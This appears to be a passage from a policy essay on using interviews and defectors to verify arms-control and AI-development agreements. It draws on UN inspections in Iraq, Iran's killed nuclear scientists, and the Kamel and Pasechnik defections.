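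The count for 28 January is uncertain. A joint IAEA and UNMOVIC statement (IAEA, 2003) gives 16 people, while UN News' version of the same announcement, *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*, gives 13. The lower figure fits better with Blix's 11 plus the two new requests described in the statement. According to both versions, UNMOVIC had still not held a private interview.

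| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked to interview privately | Private interviews held on its terms |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 January | 13 or 16 | 0 |
| 14 February | No total given | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |

Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, suggested to the Council on 27 January that interviewees might want evidence that they had not said anything the authorities would dislike. A witness could provide that evidence, but a scientist interviewed alone might later be unable to prove that he had revealed nothing. Offering him privacy could therefore make him feel less safe.

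Iraq had promised to encourage its staff to accept private interviews. Before the Council met on 27 January, the United Nations sent members a letter about interviews from Iraq's foreign minister. It is hard to know how people who feared the government understood such encouragement. On 5 February, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council that Saddam Hussein had warned scientists against revealing secrets and that Iraq would treat anyone who agreed to an interview abroad as a spy. This would explain the refusals, but the claim should be treated with caution because much of Powell's evidence that day about Iraqi weapons later proved wrong.

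UNMOVIC held its first private interviews shortly before Blix and ElBaradei met Iraqi officials in Baghdad on 8 and 9 February. Three people who had previously refused agreed to be interviewed, and Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council*, called their interviews informative. He wanted interviews without a witness or a tape recorder. A recording would protect scientists from being misquoted, but it would also let the government check every answer.

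UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* reports that UNMOVIC privately interviewed a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for two and a half, while the IAEA interviewed a chemical engineer for two and a half hours. None of the three brought an Iraqi witness. On 12 February, the IAEA privately interviewed a scientist from Iraq's former centrifuge programme, which had tried to enrich uranium. A senior biologist came to an interview with UNMOVIC that day but rejected its terms, according to *UN inspectors continue efforts to interview Iraqi scientists*.

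Blix told the Council on 7 March that 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had approached had accepted private interviews on its terms, seven of them in the previous week. By then the United States was close to invading, so Iraq had a strong incentive to appear cooperative. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, the day before the war began (Blix 2003, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*). The inspectors had held most of their private interviews in the last weeks, which left little time to compare the answers or follow them up.

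### The dispute over taking scientists abroad

American officials wanted inspectors to take Iraqi scientists and their families out of the country, where they might speak without fear. Blix resisted, saying in December 2002 that UNMOVIC would not abduct anyone or serve as a "defection agency". But UN News (2003) reported in January that he regarded interviews abroad as an available option.

The resolution could require Iraq to let a scientist leave, but the scientist still had to agree. The IAEA listed other practical problems, including the family's consent, the danger to the scientist of leaving, and protection afterwards. ElBaradei wanted assurances that interviewees could either get asylum or return safely to Iraq, but nobody could easily guarantee a safe return. Even if a scientist's spouse and children also got asylum, parents, siblings and cousins might remain within the government's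 reach.

Blix also objected because of the kind of organisation he ran. A scientist who leaves with his family, answers questions and cannot safely go home has in practice defected, even if the UN invited him. Iraqi officials could then have treated every request for an interview as an attempt to recruit their staff. The American argument was still serious, because an interview in a Baghdad hotel could never be entirely free from the government's influence. On 7 March, Blix himself acknowledged to the Council that such influence was difficult to exclude inside Iraq. He said UNMOVIC intended to request interviews abroad shortly, but the war began before any took place.

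A future treaty could reduce the problem by having inspectors regularly invite random groups of engineers to a neutral country. If all of them went home afterwards, an invitation would not single anyone out. This would do little for someone who had revealed a violation and needed to stay abroad.

### What interviewees said and what investigators found

Iraqi officials and scientists had repeatedly told inspectors that Iraq no longer had banned weapons. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned many of the same people. Its findings showed that the denials had been true on the question that mattered most to the governments that went to war. The group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

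The inspectors had good reasons not to rely on those denials. Iraqi officials had lied to earlier inspectors in the 1990s, and the witnesses might have been speaking out of fear. An Iraqi who truthfully denied knowing of any weapons would have sounded much like one who was lying. A sincere witness could also have been wrong about what colleagues elsewhere were doing. More private interviews could not have proved that no weapons remained, but they could have strengthened the case that Iraq had complied, especially if people who took part in destroying weapons in 1991 had separately given matching accounts.

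At least one scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, did hide something important. He had led the centrifuge programme, and he kept parts and plans for a uranium centrifuge buried in his garden for about twelve years. Inspectors did not find them, and he gave them to the Americans only after the invasion. They were remains of the old programme, not evidence of a new one. An interviewer who noticed Obeidi lying about nuclear equipment in 2003 could easily have concluded that he was hiding a new programme, so inspectors who detect a lie still need to find out what it conceals.

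### Interviews at AI developers

Some proposals for interviewing AI staff are domestic. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a US government agency regularly question employees of the leading AI companies, for example by interviewing researchers at the top three to five developers every month. These researchers are often among the first to notice a dangerous capability or an unexpected trend. In one of the paper's scenarios, some employees believe that their company is about to let an AI system conduct dangerous research on its own, but they do not know whom to tell. Regular interviews would let them report such concerns to the agency.

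Interviewing AI employees within the United States would be easier than verifying a treaty, because they live under the government that is asking the questions and some of them want its help. But American companies also have secrets to protect and may pressure staff to stay silent, so a domestic programme could test some of the methods before states tried them on each other. Inspectors could learn which questions produce useful answers and how often honest engineers disagree about the same project. They would need to know how common honest disagreement is to judge whether contradictory accounts from a foreign laboratory suggested deception.

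In their paper on international agreements, Wasil and colleagues propose semi-structured interviews, in which inspectors prepare topics but can pursue an unexpected answer. International inspectors would ask key staff about their security concerns, review code and assess whether the developer takes safety seriously. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer could evade this by hiding code or by moving the work to an organisation that is not registered as an AI developer. An AI treaty could make moving the work harder by copying the IAEA's approach and giving inspectors access to anyone whose work involves large numbers of AI chips, whoever employs them, though inspectors would still have to find the organisation.

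*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such interviews as highly feasible within a year, provided they take place in neutral settings and interviewees receive guarantees of safety. Interviews need no new equipment, but they can still be slow to arrange. Resolution 1441 gave inspectors stronger powers than an AI treaty is likely to give, and UNMOVIC still needed more than two months to hold its first private interview. The rating also covers only whether states could set up interviews, not whether the interviews would catch a violator.

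### Could lie detection help?

A reliable lie detector would solve much of the problem, because inspectors could ask every engineer about undeclared training runs. The polygraph, which records changes in breathing, pulse and sweating as a person answers, is not reliable enough. The US National Research Council concluded in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly. The council had less confidence in tests that screen employees for unknown offences, which are closer to what a treaty inspector would need.

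The Council also calculated what would happen if a government tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed a more accurate test than it considered realistic for screening. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, nearly 1,600 loyal employees would also fail, and only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If examiners made the test harder to fail, about 40 loyal employees would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. When the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty, is tiny, even a small rate of false alarms produces far more innocent suspects than guilty ones.

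Verifiers might do better by testing a laboratory they already suspect, where a larger share of the staff may know about a violation, but the results would still be hard to interpret. If 20 people in the same staff of 500 were hiding a violation, about 16 of them would fail at the more sensitive setting, along with 77 of the innocent, for a total of 93. If the laboratory were complying, about 80 of the 500 would fail anyway, and chance alone would produce 93 or more failures about 6 per cent of the time. To interpret the difference, inspectors would also need to know the usual false-alarm rate to within two or three percentage points, and that rate could easily change when a foreign official asks the questions through an interpreter.

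Newer research gives little reason to rely on human judgement instead. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies involving more than 24,000 people and found that they distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Software can do better in some settings. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained to detect lies, which correctly classified about 67 per cent of written statements. The statements were volunteers' descriptions of their weekend plans, and the volunteers had far less reason to prepare than an engineer protecting a state secret.

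Baker and colleagues acknowledge that better technology could make interviews relatively robust, but they decline to recommend developing it because it could be abused. A government with a reliable lie detector could use it to question dissidents or find out which employees had spoken to inspectors. It could also test the loyalty of everyone it considered for a secret AI project and exclude anyone who might later tell the truth.

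## What an interview gives away, and to whom

An interview can reveal secrets even when it uncovers no violation. The engineer in the hypothetical case may tell the inspectors about more than the training run, and the Prover may learn from the inspectors' questions what the Verifier already knows and how it found out.

Harack and colleagues write in a footnote that interviews might reveal "a lot of extraneous information to the Prover", even with fairly tightly structured questions. The footnote gives no explanation. They may have meant "Verifier", since the surrounding argument is about the risk that the Prover's secrets will reach the Verifier. But information also flows to the Prover, and a treaty between equals would expose each state to both risks.

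### What the Verifier learns from the answers

Suppose an inspector asks why the chips in a declared data centre stood idle for three days. The question is proper because chips recorded as idle could have been doing undeclared work. The engineer truthfully replies that the hall next door needed the electricity. That explains the idle time, but it also reveals that the project next door can take power from the country's largest AI laboratory. If the inspector then asks how often this happens, the answer gives a rough timetable of the project's activity.

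The engineer could refuse to answer, but a refusal can also reveal information. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that the hall houses military work. If staff refuse to discuss the hall 90 per cent of the time when it does and 10 per cent of the time when it does not, a refusal raises the inspectors' estimate to about 69 per cent. Refusals reveal nothing only if staff refuse equally often in both cases, which would also keep inspectors from learning things they need to know.

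Hesitation is weaker evidence, because honest people hesitate too. It can still be useful to an intelligence service, which loses little by taking a few extra satellite photographs of a building that made an engineer nervous.

Some questions have both a legitimate purpose and a hidden one. Harack and colleagues discuss this problem for automated tests of AI models. A Verifier could test whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so discover a weakness in the Prover's armed forces. An inspector could learn much the same thing by asking the model's developers which images it tends to misread.

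The Verifier also learns about the interviewees. Before the first question, it usually has a name, a job title and a workplace. After two hours, it may know that an engineer resents a manager or needs money for a relative's medical care, which would interest a recruiter of spies. Harack and colleagues note that even where people in important posts live and work can matter to national security. The names alone may not be worth protecting at a company that already lists hundreds of contributors to its models, but a secret laboratory's staff list might be one of its most sensitive documents.

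### How harmless answers add up

A state can train its staff to keep obvious secrets, but it is much harder to stop them from revealing facts that are sensitive only when combined.

To use invented figures, suppose the Prover has declared a training run that used 16,000 chips for 100 days. One engineer says that about eight chips failed each day. If the inspectors know from their own country's data centres that roughly one such chip in 2,000 fails each day, this supports the declared number. A second engineer says that the chips ran at about 40 per cent of their maximum speed, which the manufacturer gives as 10^15 operations per second. The inspectors can now estimate the size of the run:

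16,000 chips × 8,640,000 seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 5.5 × 10^25 operations

A treaty that limits or registers large training runs entitles the inspectors to know how much computation a run used. But if the Verifier's own laboratories needed three times as much to train a model of similar ability, the Verifier also learns that the Prover has found a much more efficient method, even though neither engineer mentioned the method or broke a rule.

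Remarks about staff can add up in the same way. An engineer's remark that a colleague moved to another project in March reveals little by itself. But if four others mention similar moves that month, and all five colleagues specialised in guiding drones, the inspectors can guess what the new project is, even if it has nothing to do with the treaty.

An official who sits in on every interview can keep track of what the staff have said, but cannot know what else the Verifier has collected. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a related problem with automated reports of chip use. Each report might confirm only that a laboratory had followed the rules, yet the timing of the reports could reveal how often it runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and publications, the reports could indicate when its next model will be ready. Daley adds that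 a state must also consider what a rival with better tools could later infer from the stored data. Interview notes carry the same risk, because a remark that means nothing to the inspector who writes it down may become useful years later, when software compares it with thousands of others.

This makes the harm from an interview hard to estimate in advance, and a cautious government will probably assume the worst. Daley expects such caution to reinforce itself. When the Prover releases less information, the Verifier becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the Prover more suspicious.

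### What the Prover learns from the questions

The Verifier reveals information to the Prover before the interview starts. If inspectors ask for an engineer by name, the Prover learns that the Verifier has the name and considers the person important. If the engineer is not on any list the Prover supplied, the Prover will want to know where the Verifier got the name.

The questions reveal more. An inspector who asks what happened in a particular building on 9 May evidently has some information about that building and date, while one who asks how many buildings the laboratory uses may not know. But inspectors also test a witness's honesty by asking questions they can already answer. The Prover can also learn from what inspectors don't ask. If they spend a week at a laboratory without mentioning its second site, its managers may conclude that the site is still secret, though the inspectors may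 be avoiding the subject to protect a source.

Interviewing engineers in private does little to keep the questions from the Prover. In a supervised interview, the Prover's official hears every question. After a private one, managers can ask the engineer to repeat the questions, and an engineer who fears them will probably comply. The managers can then prepare the next interviewee. Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep the content of their automated tests secret, because a Prover that knows a test can design a model to pass it, but inspectors cannot keep a question secret once they have asked it.

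A question can also endanger whoever supplied the information behind it. If an inspector asks about something that happened on 9 May and only nine people knew of it, the Prover has nine suspects. It could narrow the search by giving each of several employees a slightly different version of a fact and seeing which one an inspector repeats. The Prover's spies might also steal the source's identity from the Verifier's files. Harack and colleagues consider this a danger to whistleblowers even where the Verifier follows strict security rules.

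Finally, inspectors can reveal their own country's technical secrets. The people best qualified to question AI engineers may come from the Verifier's leading laboratories. If one of them asks whether a training run had a certain fault, or whether the engineers used a certain trick to prevent it, the Prover may learn about a problem or solution it had not discovered.

### The disclosure dilemma

The most useful interview questions often come from secret intelligence. Acton (2014) explains in *International Verification and Intelligence* that national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while international inspectors can visit a site and have the legitimacy to confirm or refute an allegation. The inspectors need leads from the agencies, but an agency that shares a lead may lose its source.

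In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this choice a "disclosure dilemma". A state faces one when it has information that would help expose a violation, but disclosing it widely would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the state. Carnegie and Carson call this harm an "adaptation cost". For example, if a state reveals what it heard on a tapped telephone, the target will stop using that line, and if it reveals what a human source reported, the source may go to prison or die.

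Governments have sometimes published intelligence despite this drawback and sometimes withheld it to avoid the drawback. In 1962 the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which helped President Kennedy win support at home and abroad. A CIA memorandum of March 1963 complained that as a result "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme. They recognised that publicity would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but kept the information to themselves.

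A state can leave out the sensitive details and publish only its conclusion. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, because others cannot check the claim and have reason to distrust a government with a stake in the outcome. Inspectors who try to protect a source in an interview face a similar problem. They could ask about unusual events in the spring instead of about 9 May, but a dishonest engineer could easily evade the broader question.

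*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) proposes giving the details to an international organisation that can check them, keep them secret and announce only its conclusions. Carnegie and Carson tested this with data on intelligence that states had given to the IAEA, and found that after the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is the more direct evidence for their theory. The fall in suspected facilities could have other causes, including changes in the agency's powers and in relations between states.

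An international inspection organisation can also leak. After someone passed a graph to the Associated Press, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that careless handling of outside information could seriously damage the IAEA's credibility. A staff member at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states with strong cyber espionage capabilities to get into some of its systems. What someone tells international inspectors may therefore reach a government that has no part in the inspection.

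Interviews also limit how much confidentiality can achieve. An organisation can keep an intelligence report secret, but its inspectors have to reveal part of the contents when they question someone about it. How much harm this does depends on whether the Prover can act on what it learns. A state that learns that satellites can see its data centre may have no affordable way to hide the building, so inspectors can ask about it fairly freely. Removing an informant is easier than hiding a building. This is a problem for an AI agreement, because questions about what the chips are computing are likely to depend on human sources or intercepted messages.

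### Five questions about one training run

The hypothetical run of 16,000 chips for 100 days shows how the two kinds of disclosure can occur together. Suppose the Prover has declared the run, and inspectors want to know whether anyone used the chips for something else or secretly kept training the model. They interview an engineer who helped maintain the chips.

| Question | What the answer shows about compliance | What else the Verifier may learn | What the Prover may learn from the question |
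|---|---|---|---|
| When did the run start and finish? | Whether the dates match the declaration and the electricity records | How quickly the laboratory can train a model of this size | Almost nothing, because its own declaration prompts the question |
| How many chips failed in a typical week? | Whether the declared number of chips is plausible | How reliable the Prover's chips are, and how many spares it needs | That the Verifier can estimate the number of chips from failures |
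| Why did the run stop for three days in April? | Whether the chips did undeclared work during the gap | Weaknesses in the power supply, or which projects have priority | That the Verifier knew about the stop, perhaps from a satellite or an informant |
| Who else could run programs on these chips? | Whether another group could have used them secretly | Names, roles and possible links to the armed forces | That the Verifier probably lacks a complete list of users |
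| Why did someone copy the model to another building on 9 May? | Whether training continued at an undeclared site | The existence of another project or customer | That the Verifier knows about the copy, which few people could have told it |

The first question gives away little about either side, but a Prover that planned to cheat would have prepared the answer. The last question could expose a violation directly, but it is also the most dangerous for the Verifier's source. If the copy went to a lawful military project, the Prover would have to reveal a secret to clear itself.

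The questions can also give away more together than separately. Suppose 60 people knew about the stop in April and nine knew about the copy, but only two engineers knew about both. If inspectors ask both questions, the Prover may suspect those two. The suspicion could be wrong, because the Verifier may have learned of the stop from a satellite, but the engineers might still lose their jobs or their freedom.

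Inspectors could therefore ask about the April stop, not mention 9 May, and hope that the engineer brings up the copy unprompted. But if they always avoid questions that might identify a source, the Prover will rarely have to explain the events it most wants to hide.

### Iran's nuclear scientists

For an interviewee, the worst outcome is being killed by someone who used information from the inspectors. Iran says this has happened to its nuclear scientists. Attackers did kill the scientists, but Iran has not shown that they used information from IAEA interviews.

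The UN Security Council published some of the scientists' names itself. In March 2007 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1747, which sanctioned a list of Iranians, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior scientist at the defence ministry. According to his entry, the IAEA had asked to interview him about a research centre he used to run, and Iran had refused. Iran's foreign minister told the Council that his country had let inspectors make more than 20 visits to sensitive military sites, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007). Iran may have refused the interview, despite opening those sites, because it feared for Fakhrizadeh's safety or for what he might reveal about past work. The second motive is plausible, because the IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear weapon before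 the end of 2003.

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists. A bomb wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, who was also on the 2007 list. The last of the four, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, died in Tehran on 11 January 2012 when a magnetic bomb attached to his car exploded. Iran blamed American and Israeli agents. Its deputy ambassador to the UN, Eshagh Al Habib, told the Security Council of a "high suspicion" that the killers had used the sanctions list and IAEA interviews with scientists to choose their targets, RFE/RL reported. He added that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info*. Even if that meeting took place, it does not show that anyone passed on his name.

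Fakhrizadeh's case suggests that an attacker did not need the interviews. As far as is publicly known, the IAEA never questioned him. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named him on television while presenting documents that Israeli agents had taken from an Iranian archive. Attackers killed him in November 2020.

Israel killed many more scientists during its war with Iran in June 2025, and this time it did so openly. The Israeli military named eleven of them, and media reports bring the total to almost 20, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 bombing, was among the scientists killed. The attacks also killed many members of the scientists' families.

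Iran's accusations became more specific that year. Fair Observer reported that Iran said its intelligence services had obtained documents showing that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel the names of Iranian scientists. In July Iran's consul general in India, Hassan Mohseni Fard, alleged that IAEA staff had leaked information, including addresses, that made the killing of 16 scientists possible (Singh, 2025, *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*). The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, replied that the leaked documents included publicly available records of Grossi's visits and fell well short of the proof Iran had promised.

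Evidence that many of the dead had met inspectors would not prove that the IAEA exposed them. Inspectors want to question the people who know most about a nuclear programme, and an enemy trying to stop it will look for the same people and can find them without the inspectors' help. Israel had the stolen archive and an extensive spy network, and some of the scientists taught at universities, where their names and workplaces were hardly secret. To show that the IAEA was responsible, Iran would need evidence that a particular piece of information came from the agency and reached the attackers. The agency would also find it difficult to prove that none of its staff or computers ever leaked a name.

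But a government can become more cautious without proof. The day after the ceasefire in June 2025, Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and by 4 July the agency's inspectors had left the country, according to Iran International. Iran had reasons other than the fear of leaks, including the bombing of its nuclear sites and anger that Grossi had not condemned it, so the vote is poor evidence of how much that fear alone affects a state's willingness to accept interviews.

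Iran's treatment of the surviving scientists shows more directly what it feared. According to Iran International, a senior Iranian official told The Telegraph in August 2025 that most of them had moved to safe houses in Tehran or the north. Universities had replaced those who taught with people unconnected to the nuclear programme. The newspaper also saw more than 15 of the survivors' names on an Israeli list of about 100 people. Hiding the scientists may protect them from another attack, but it makes them harder for inspectors to find.

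## Defection: why the disclosure cannot be limited

A state can hide its scientists from foreign inspectors, but it cannot control what they say after they defect. Most defections are not provided for in any agreement. The insiders leave for personal or political reasons, and the Verifier uses whatever it learns from them.

States could also make defection part of an agreement by guaranteeing asylum to insiders who report a violation. The Prover would promise to let them and their families leave, and the Verifier would promise to take them in. Resolution 1441 came close by letting inspectors take Iraqi scientists abroad, though Iraq had not negotiated the terms.

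If a state rejects an asylum clause, an engineer can still defect at a foreign conference. But the state keeps its travel bans and passport controls, and it avoids giving its staff a new reason to leave. The clause therefore harms the state only through the extra defections it would cause.

### The argument that a defector can reveal everything

Harack and colleagues warn in a footnote that a whistleblower who physically defects to the Verifier could reveal "every key secret known by that person". They add that this risk would affect whether states accept the method, but they do not explain why the disclosure would go so far. The argument seems to need four premises:

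- People do not sort their memories by what is relevant to a treaty.
- The receiving state controls the questioning.
- The questioning can last for months.
- Nobody can take the information back afterwards.

The 1995 defection of the Iraqi general Hussein Kamel is a good test because both the UN's record of his interview and an Iraqi intelligence report on the damage are public.

### Three hours with Hussein Kamel

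Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the programmes that developed Iraq's banned weapons. He left Baghdad on 7 August 1995 and reached Jordan the next day. On the evening of 22 August, he met Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the predecessor of UNMOVIC. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* lists three other people at the start of the meeting: Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA, Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM, who took the notes, and an interpreter from the Jordanian king's court. They talked for about three hours.

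| Programme | What Kamel said had ended | What he said Iraq still had |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | All work on enriching uranium | Blueprints on microfiche, and some equipment recovered from burial |
| Biological | Everything; "nothing remained" | Nothing that he mentioned |
| Missiles | Every banned missile, destroyed | Two hidden Russian launchers, blueprints and production moulds |
| Chemical | All weapons, destroyed on his orders | A former weapons factory that now made pesticides |

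Some of his answers were useful leads. He said that Saddam's Special Guards had hidden the two launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme, and named two people who knew the location. He also confirmed that Iraq had developed its centrifuges at Rashdiyah, although Iraqi officials insisted that the work had taken place elsewhere.

Other answers were weak evidence. Kamel said that Iraq had filled "very few" missile warheads with biological agents. Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. But Iraq had given Ekeus that number five days earlier, so Kamel's agreement added little. Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons before or after inspections began, and Kamel said after. Moments later, when Smidovich said that inspectors had found no traces, Kamel seemed to say before.

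### How well the four premises hold

Kamel went beyond banned weapons and told the inspectors things they had not asked about. He described how the Republican Guard had driven back an Iranian attack and how his factories had built 80 boats a day. He complained that members of the ruling party now had to pass a religious exam. He also said that Iraq had planned to invade Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

The Iraqi government cared a great deal about some of the extra information. *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995), written a week after the interview, assessed the defection without mentioning banned weapons. The service believed that Kamel had told the Americans about Iraq's plans against its neighbours, and it feared that the United States would use his contacts among Iraqi commanders to start a military revolt.

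But a defector's knowledge and memory also limit disclosure. Kamel could not recall the names of several biological agents, and he did not know the exact location of the launchers because the guards kept moving them. A state can limit the loss from any one defection by giving each employee access to fewer secrets, although a defector who brings documents or computer files can reveal far more than anyone could remember.

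The Prover does not control the questioning of a defector, but the Verifier may not control it either. Jordan hosted Kamel, and a member of its royal court heard every question the UN asked him. American, British and Jordanian intelligence officers also questioned him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regime's Priority Was Blueprints, Not Arsenal, Defector Told U.N.* Hansard (1995), the official record of the British parliament, shows that the government declined to comment when a member asked in October 1995 what Jordan or the United States had passed on. The Prover may therefore never find out which governments have its secrets.

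An asylum treaty could forbid the Verifier to ask about unrelated matters, but the Prover could not check whether the Verifier complied. Intelligence officers could visit the defector at home years later, and the defector might raise the forbidden subjects without being asked. A defector can refuse to answer, as Kamel did when he ended the discussion of chemical weapons by saying "enough for today", but someone who needs the host's money and protection may find it hard to keep refusing.

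Kamel stayed in Jordan for six months, so his hosts had far more time to question him than the UN, which had one evening. With that much time, questioners can return to a subject, show the defector photographs and compare the answers with other intelligence. This makes lies easier to detect, and it also lets the questioners combine small facts into larger secrets. But a defector who has nothing new to report may start to guess or invent to stay useful. Kamel himself eventually lost his audience and became "a man without a future", as Ekeus told the Los Angeles Times.

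The premise that disclosure is irreversible is the hardest to dispute. Kamel later returned to Iraq, but he could not take back what he had disclosed. The Prover can still reduce the harm, because it usually knows who has left and can list what that person had access to. It can change passwords, move equipment and abandon plans, which it would not know to do if an undetected spy had passed on the same facts. But it cannot easily replace a weapon design or give its leading scientists new identities.

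The four premises show that the Prover cannot limit in advance what a defector will reveal and has to plan for the disclosure of everything the person knew. They do not quite show that a defector will reveal every key secret.

### What Iraq handed over

Iraq made its biggest admissions before the UN had questioned Kamel. In early August, Iraq had threatened to stop cooperating with inspectors unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. It withdrew the threat within a week of Kamel's defection. When Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz heard that Ekeus was going to Jordan, he phoned Ekeus and begged him to come to Baghdad first.

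Ekeus did so, and on 17 August Iraqi officials admitted for the first time that they had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Three days later, as Ekeus was leaving, they directed him to a farm that they said belonged to Kamel. His team found boxes in a locked chicken house containing well over half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear programme, along with computer disks, videotapes and banned components.

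Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden all this from the government. The Independent reported that a gardener told an Arabic-speaking inspector that special forces had brought the boxes on 10 August, after Kamel had fled. Ekeus did not believe Iraq's account and thought Iraq wanted to make Kamel less useful to the inspectors.

Iraq apparently decided to confess before Kamel could expose it. A defection can therefore produce evidence even if the defector says little, as long as the Prover expects to be exposed and has something to gain from appearing honest, as Iraq did because it wanted the sanctions lifted. A state under no such pressure might destroy the evidence instead.

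The confession was also incomplete. The boxes did not include the archives of the defence ministry or of the headquarters of Kamel's own organisation. The journalist Barton Gellman said in Frontline's *a defector's revelations* that the biological documents covered research but not how Iraq had turned germs into weapons.

US Vice President Dick Cheney later used the case to argue against relying on inspectors. He told war veterans that "we often learned more as the result of defections" than from inspections (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002). He was partly right. In June 1995, UNSCOM had reported that most of its work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete. Iraq had by then admitted making 260 kilograms of the nerve agent VX. By November, it had admitted to 3.3 tonnes, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation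 of the Iraq War.

Cheney's claim is less convincing for biological weapons. In Arms Control Today's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*, Ekeus explained that inspectors had compared Iraq's imports with its civilian needs. Iraq had bought many times more fermenters and bacterial growth medium than its declared activities required. It admitted to an offensive biological programme on 1 July 1995, five weeks before Kamel left, but still denied putting the agents into weapons. The inspectors also needed their earlier work to recognise what was missing from the boxes.

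### How governments used his testimony

Kamel had told the UN that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. John Barry of Newsweek told CNN (2003) that the CIA and British intelligence had also interviewed Kamel, and Newsweek reported that he had given them the same account. British analysts took it seriously at first. On 24 August 1995, the government's Joint Intelligence Committee mentioned Kamel's claim when it judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a significant hidden stock of chemical weapons. But it thought another claim attributed to him, that Iraq had been three months from completing a nuclear weapon in 1991, was very unlikely to be true.

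Seven years later, American and British leaders cited Kamel in making the case for war. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* lists President George W. Bush, Colin Powell and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, among them. Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had admitted making four tons of VX only after Kamel's defection, but he left out Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons. Cheney said that testimony from defectors, including Kamel, showed that Saddam had resumed his efforts to get nuclear weapons. But when Zifferero asked Kamel about current nuclear work, Kamel said there was none. Kamel died in 1996, so he could not have known what Iraq was doing in 2002.

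Newsweek revealed the omission in late February 2003, less than a month before the invasion. A CIA spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Two days later, Glen Rangwala of Cambridge University put the UN's record of the interview online, according to FAIR, an American media-monitoring group. Newsweek also reported that the inspectors had kept Kamel's claim secret to bluff Saddam into disclosing more.

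There were reasons to doubt Kamel's claim. A former British intelligence official told the Iraq Inquiry that Kamel might have known less about the chemical weapons than about the biological programme. Ekeus thought Kamel was mistaken, though perhaps sincere, in saying that Iraq had destroyed everything. Documents supported his account of past production, but Iraq had kept poor evidence of the destruction. None of this justified hiding the claim from the public while citing Kamel as an authority on the same weapons. The Iraq Survey Group's findings later supported him on the main point.

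For a complying Prover, this is a serious objection to verification by defection. A defector may truthfully clear the Prover of a violation, but the receiving government still learns the Prover's secrets and decides whether anyone else hears the defector's testimony.

### Vladimir Pasechnik and a treaty without inspectors

Defection is most valuable when the Verifier has few other ways to learn the truth. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. It then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian work. Western governments had suspicions, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but satellite photographs could not show what scientists were growing inside the buildings.

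Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France in October 1989. He told British intelligence that the programme was far larger than Western analysts had thought and that it included work on plague that antibiotics could not cure. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Soviet leaders in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites.

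The visits show why a defector's report is only a starting point. The Soviet authorities had known of the defection for more than a year, which gave them time to clean up the sites and prepare their staff. They still denied having an offensive programme, although the visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, supported much of Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the British and Americans.

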